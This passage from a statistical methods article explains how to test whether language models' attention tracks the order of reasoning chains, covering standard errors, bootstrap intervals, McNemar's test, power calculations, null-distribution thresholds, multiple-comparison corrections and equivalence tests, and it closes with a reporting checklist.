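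$$\bar g_i = A_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik}, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar g_i$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same kind of subtraction, question by question, for comparing two models on one benchmark.

The gaps vary for two reasons. Examples differ in their true gaps, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ex}}$, and different shuffles of one chain give different results, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ord}}$. The standard error of the mean gap combines them:

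$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{ex}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ord}}^2/K}{n}}$$

To estimate $\sigma_{\text{ord}}^2$, the experimenter calculates the variance across shuffles within each example and averages these variances. Subtracting $\sigma_{\text{ord}}^2/K$ from the variance of the $\bar g_i$ leaves $\sigma_{\text{ex}}^2$.

Suppose $\sigma_{\text{ex}}$ is 16 points and $\sigma_{\text{ord}}$ is 12. With 50 examples and one shuffle per example, the standard error is 2.8 points. Using five shuffles per example reduces it to 2.4, while using 100 examples with one shuffle each reduces it to 2.0. More shuffles help little once differences between examples account for most of the error. Treating the 250 gaps from five shuffles as independent would give a standard error of about 1.3, which is far too small.

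The spread of results from repeating the experiment with new shuffles of the same 50 chains is also misleading as a measure of uncertainty, because it leaves out the variation between examples. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) criticizes benchmark studies for the equivalent mistake of rerunning a model on fixed questions and treating the spread as the full uncertainty.

A bootstrap interval requires no formula for the standard error. The experimenter draws 50 examples at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping all the shuffles of each example together, then calculates the mean gap. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 mean gaps, whose 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval. Liu resampled whole problems 10,000 times in this way to calculate intervals for differences in accuracy.

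### Right and wrong answers

Accuracy needs a different test because each answer is simply right or wrong. McNemar's test uses only the examples on which the two versions disagree. Let $b$ be the number that go from right to wrong after the shuffle, and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. If shuffling makes no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and for $b \neq c$ the exact p-value is

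$$p = 2\sum_{x=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{x}\, 0.5^{\,b+c}$$

If 9 of 50 answers become wrong and 2 become right, accuracy falls by 14 points but $p$ is 0.065. If 8 become wrong and 1 becomes right, the fall is the same but $p$ is 0.039. Two accuracy figures are therefore not enough to run the test. With several shuffles per example, each score is a fraction, so the bootstrap is more suitable.

Confidence intervals for accuracy also need care when the sample is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks and found that both the usual normal approximation and the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 50 questions correctly, the normal approximation gives an interval of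 zero width, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 93% to 100%.

### What 50 examples can distinguish

Basu and Chakraborty do not report how much the gap varied between examples or give intervals for their 15 gaps. The calculations below assume a standard deviation of 20 points. Because this figure is not estimated from their data, the table also shows results for 10 points.

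| With 50 examples per condition | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one gap | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 95% interval for a gap of 7 | 1.3 to 12.7 | 4.2 to 9.8 |
| True gap detectable with 80% power | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| 95% interval for the difference between gaps of 7 and 3 | −3.9 to 11.9 | 0.03 to 7.97 |
| Power to detect a true difference of 4 | 17% | 52% |
| Examples per condition for 80% power | about 390 | about 98 |

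With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20/√50 = 2.8 and the 95% interval is about ±5.7. A gap of 7 can therefore be distinguished from zero but not reliably from a gap of 3, because the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is √2 × 2.8 = 4.0, as large as the difference itself. The R1 model had these two gaps, 7 on GSM8K and 3 on MedQA, and the paper labels the first "semantic" and the second "positional".

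Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. For two separate sets of examples, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{4^2} \approx 390$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. Halving the standard deviation cuts the requirement to a quarter. Comparing two models on the same examples also helps if their gaps rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5, about 195 examples would be enough instead of 390.

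A pilot with about 30 examples would replace the assumed standard deviation with a rough estimate. If the pilot is used to choose the heads, layers or threshold, its examples should not be reused in the main test.

### Thresholds chosen before and after the results

Basu and Chakraborty say they placed their 7-point cutoff at a natural break in the results. But any list of 15 numbers has breaks, and random variation changes where they fall. If all 15 true gaps were 7.5 points, which is about the average of the published gaps, a standard error of 2.8 would typically spread the measured gaps from roughly 3 to 12 points. The cutoff would then label some "semantic" and others "positional" even though their true gaps were identical.

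The published gaps vary more than that, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so if the assumed standard error is right, some of the true gaps probably differ. Chance alone would produce this much spread only if the standard deviation between examples were about 38 points. But that doesn't show that 7 points is the right cutoff. With a standard error of 2.8 points, a true gap of 5 would reach the cutoff in about a quarter of repeated experiments.

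An experimenter can set a threshold beforehand by measuring the gaps that appear when there is no real chain to detect. If the main test uses five shuffles per chain, the experimenter makes six, treats one as the real chain, and subtracts the average result for the other five from its result. The average of these differences over all the examples is one null gap. Repeating this with a new random choice of "real" chain in each example produces a null distribution. With the earlier $\sigma_{\text{ord}}$ of 12 points and 50 examples, 95% of null gaps would lie within about ±3.6 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model to measure the differences its method finds when nothing has changed.

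The null distribution tests whether the original order differs from a random order in these particular chains. It does not include the variation between examples, so a claim about new problems still needs the bootstrap interval. The null shuffles must also follow the same rules as the main test. If the main test keeps the answer at the end, every null shuffle must too, or the null gaps will include changes caused by moving the answer.

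A threshold from a null distribution shrinks as the number of examples grows, so with enough examples even a trivial gap exceeds it. Showing that a gap is large enough to matter requires a second threshold, chosen for its practical meaning. Liu set one for the experiments with wrong final numbers, deciding in advance that copying rates above 70% would count against the idea that the model specifically looks for the correct answer. The choice of 70% was a judgment, but any threshold from 50% to 85% would have led to the same conclusion. An attention study could run a pilot and set its threshold at the smallest gap for which blocking the heads' attention to the chain noticeably changes the answer.

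### Many tasks, layers and heads

Fifteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive when no true gap exists. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.33% here. The size of gap needed to pass then depends on the standard deviation, which nobody has reported. If it is 20, a gap has to be at least 8.7 points, and only five of the published gaps pass, with both 7-point results on GSM8K falling short. If it is 10, the cutoff is 4.4 points and ten gaps pass, including two below the published threshold.

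Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. With 15 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models in all 15 possible pairs, using 1,497 questions. Five pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after correction with either method.

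Testing heads separately makes the problem much larger. In a model with 1,920 heads, about 96 would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found "active" regions. The paper reproduces the mistake in a language model with random weights, where uncorrected tests across layers and components found significant correlations with the sentiment of film reviews.

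For heads, the null shuffles provide a correction that accounts for many heads behaving alike. In each round, the experimenter calculates a null gap for every head and records only the largest. A real gap above the 95th percentile of these maxima is unlikely to be just the largest of 1,920 chance results. An experimenter who only wants to choose candidates for ablation can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the selected heads. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, offers both this method and Holm's.

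### Showing that a gap is negligible

Basu and Chakraborty call Qwen3-0.6B's attention "purely positional" because its gaps were between 0 and 6 points. But a gap can exist even if its confidence interval includes zero. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a measured gap of 0 has a 95% interval from −5.7 to 5.7, so the true gap could be 5.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the true gap lies inside it. At the 5% level, the test passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap fits within the margin. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) counts a result as equivalence if the interval lies entirely inside the margin, a difference if it lies entirely outside, and inconclusive otherwise.

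With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 20, the 90% interval is about ±4.7 points. Even with a generous margin of ±7, only two of Qwen3-0.6B's five gaps, those of 0 and 2, could be confirmed as negligible. The gaps of 3, 3 and 6 would be inconclusive. With a margin of ±3, all five gaps would be inconclusive.

If the true gap is zero, showing that it lies within ±3 points with 80% power takes

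$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{0.95} + z_{0.90})\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282) \times 20}{3}\right)^2 \approx 380$$

examples, where $m$ is the margin, or about 95 if the standard deviation is 10. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses $z_{0.80}$ in place of $z_{0.90}$, which would give 275 examples. That is too few, because the interval can cross the margin on either side, and the power would be only about 60%.

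Researchers also have to set the margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin its results would satisfy, but presents it only as a bound on the effects it can rule out, not as proof of equivalence. A gap can differ from zero and still be negligible. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, which is within the preset margin of 10.

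### What to report

A report of a shuffled-chain attention test should state:

- the model, tasks and number of examples, with the number excluded and the reason;
- the unit shuffled, the number of random orders per example, and whether the answer stayed in last place;
- the formula for the attention measure, with the reading token, layers, heads and treatment of attention sinks;
- the mean gap for every task, its 95% interval and the method used to calculate it;
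- the standard deviations between examples and between orders, clearly distinguished from standard errors, as the conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) also asks;
- accuracy with the ordered chain, the shuffled chain and no chain, and how many answers changed in each direction;
- the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power;
- every threshold and equivalence margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results;
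- how they built the null distribution;
- how many tasks, layers, heads and measures they tried, including those they left out of the paper, and how they corrected for them;
- which examples they used to select heads and which to test them;
- where to find the results for each example, with identifiers that match across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) could not run McNemar's test on one of its main comparisons because its records lacked this link.
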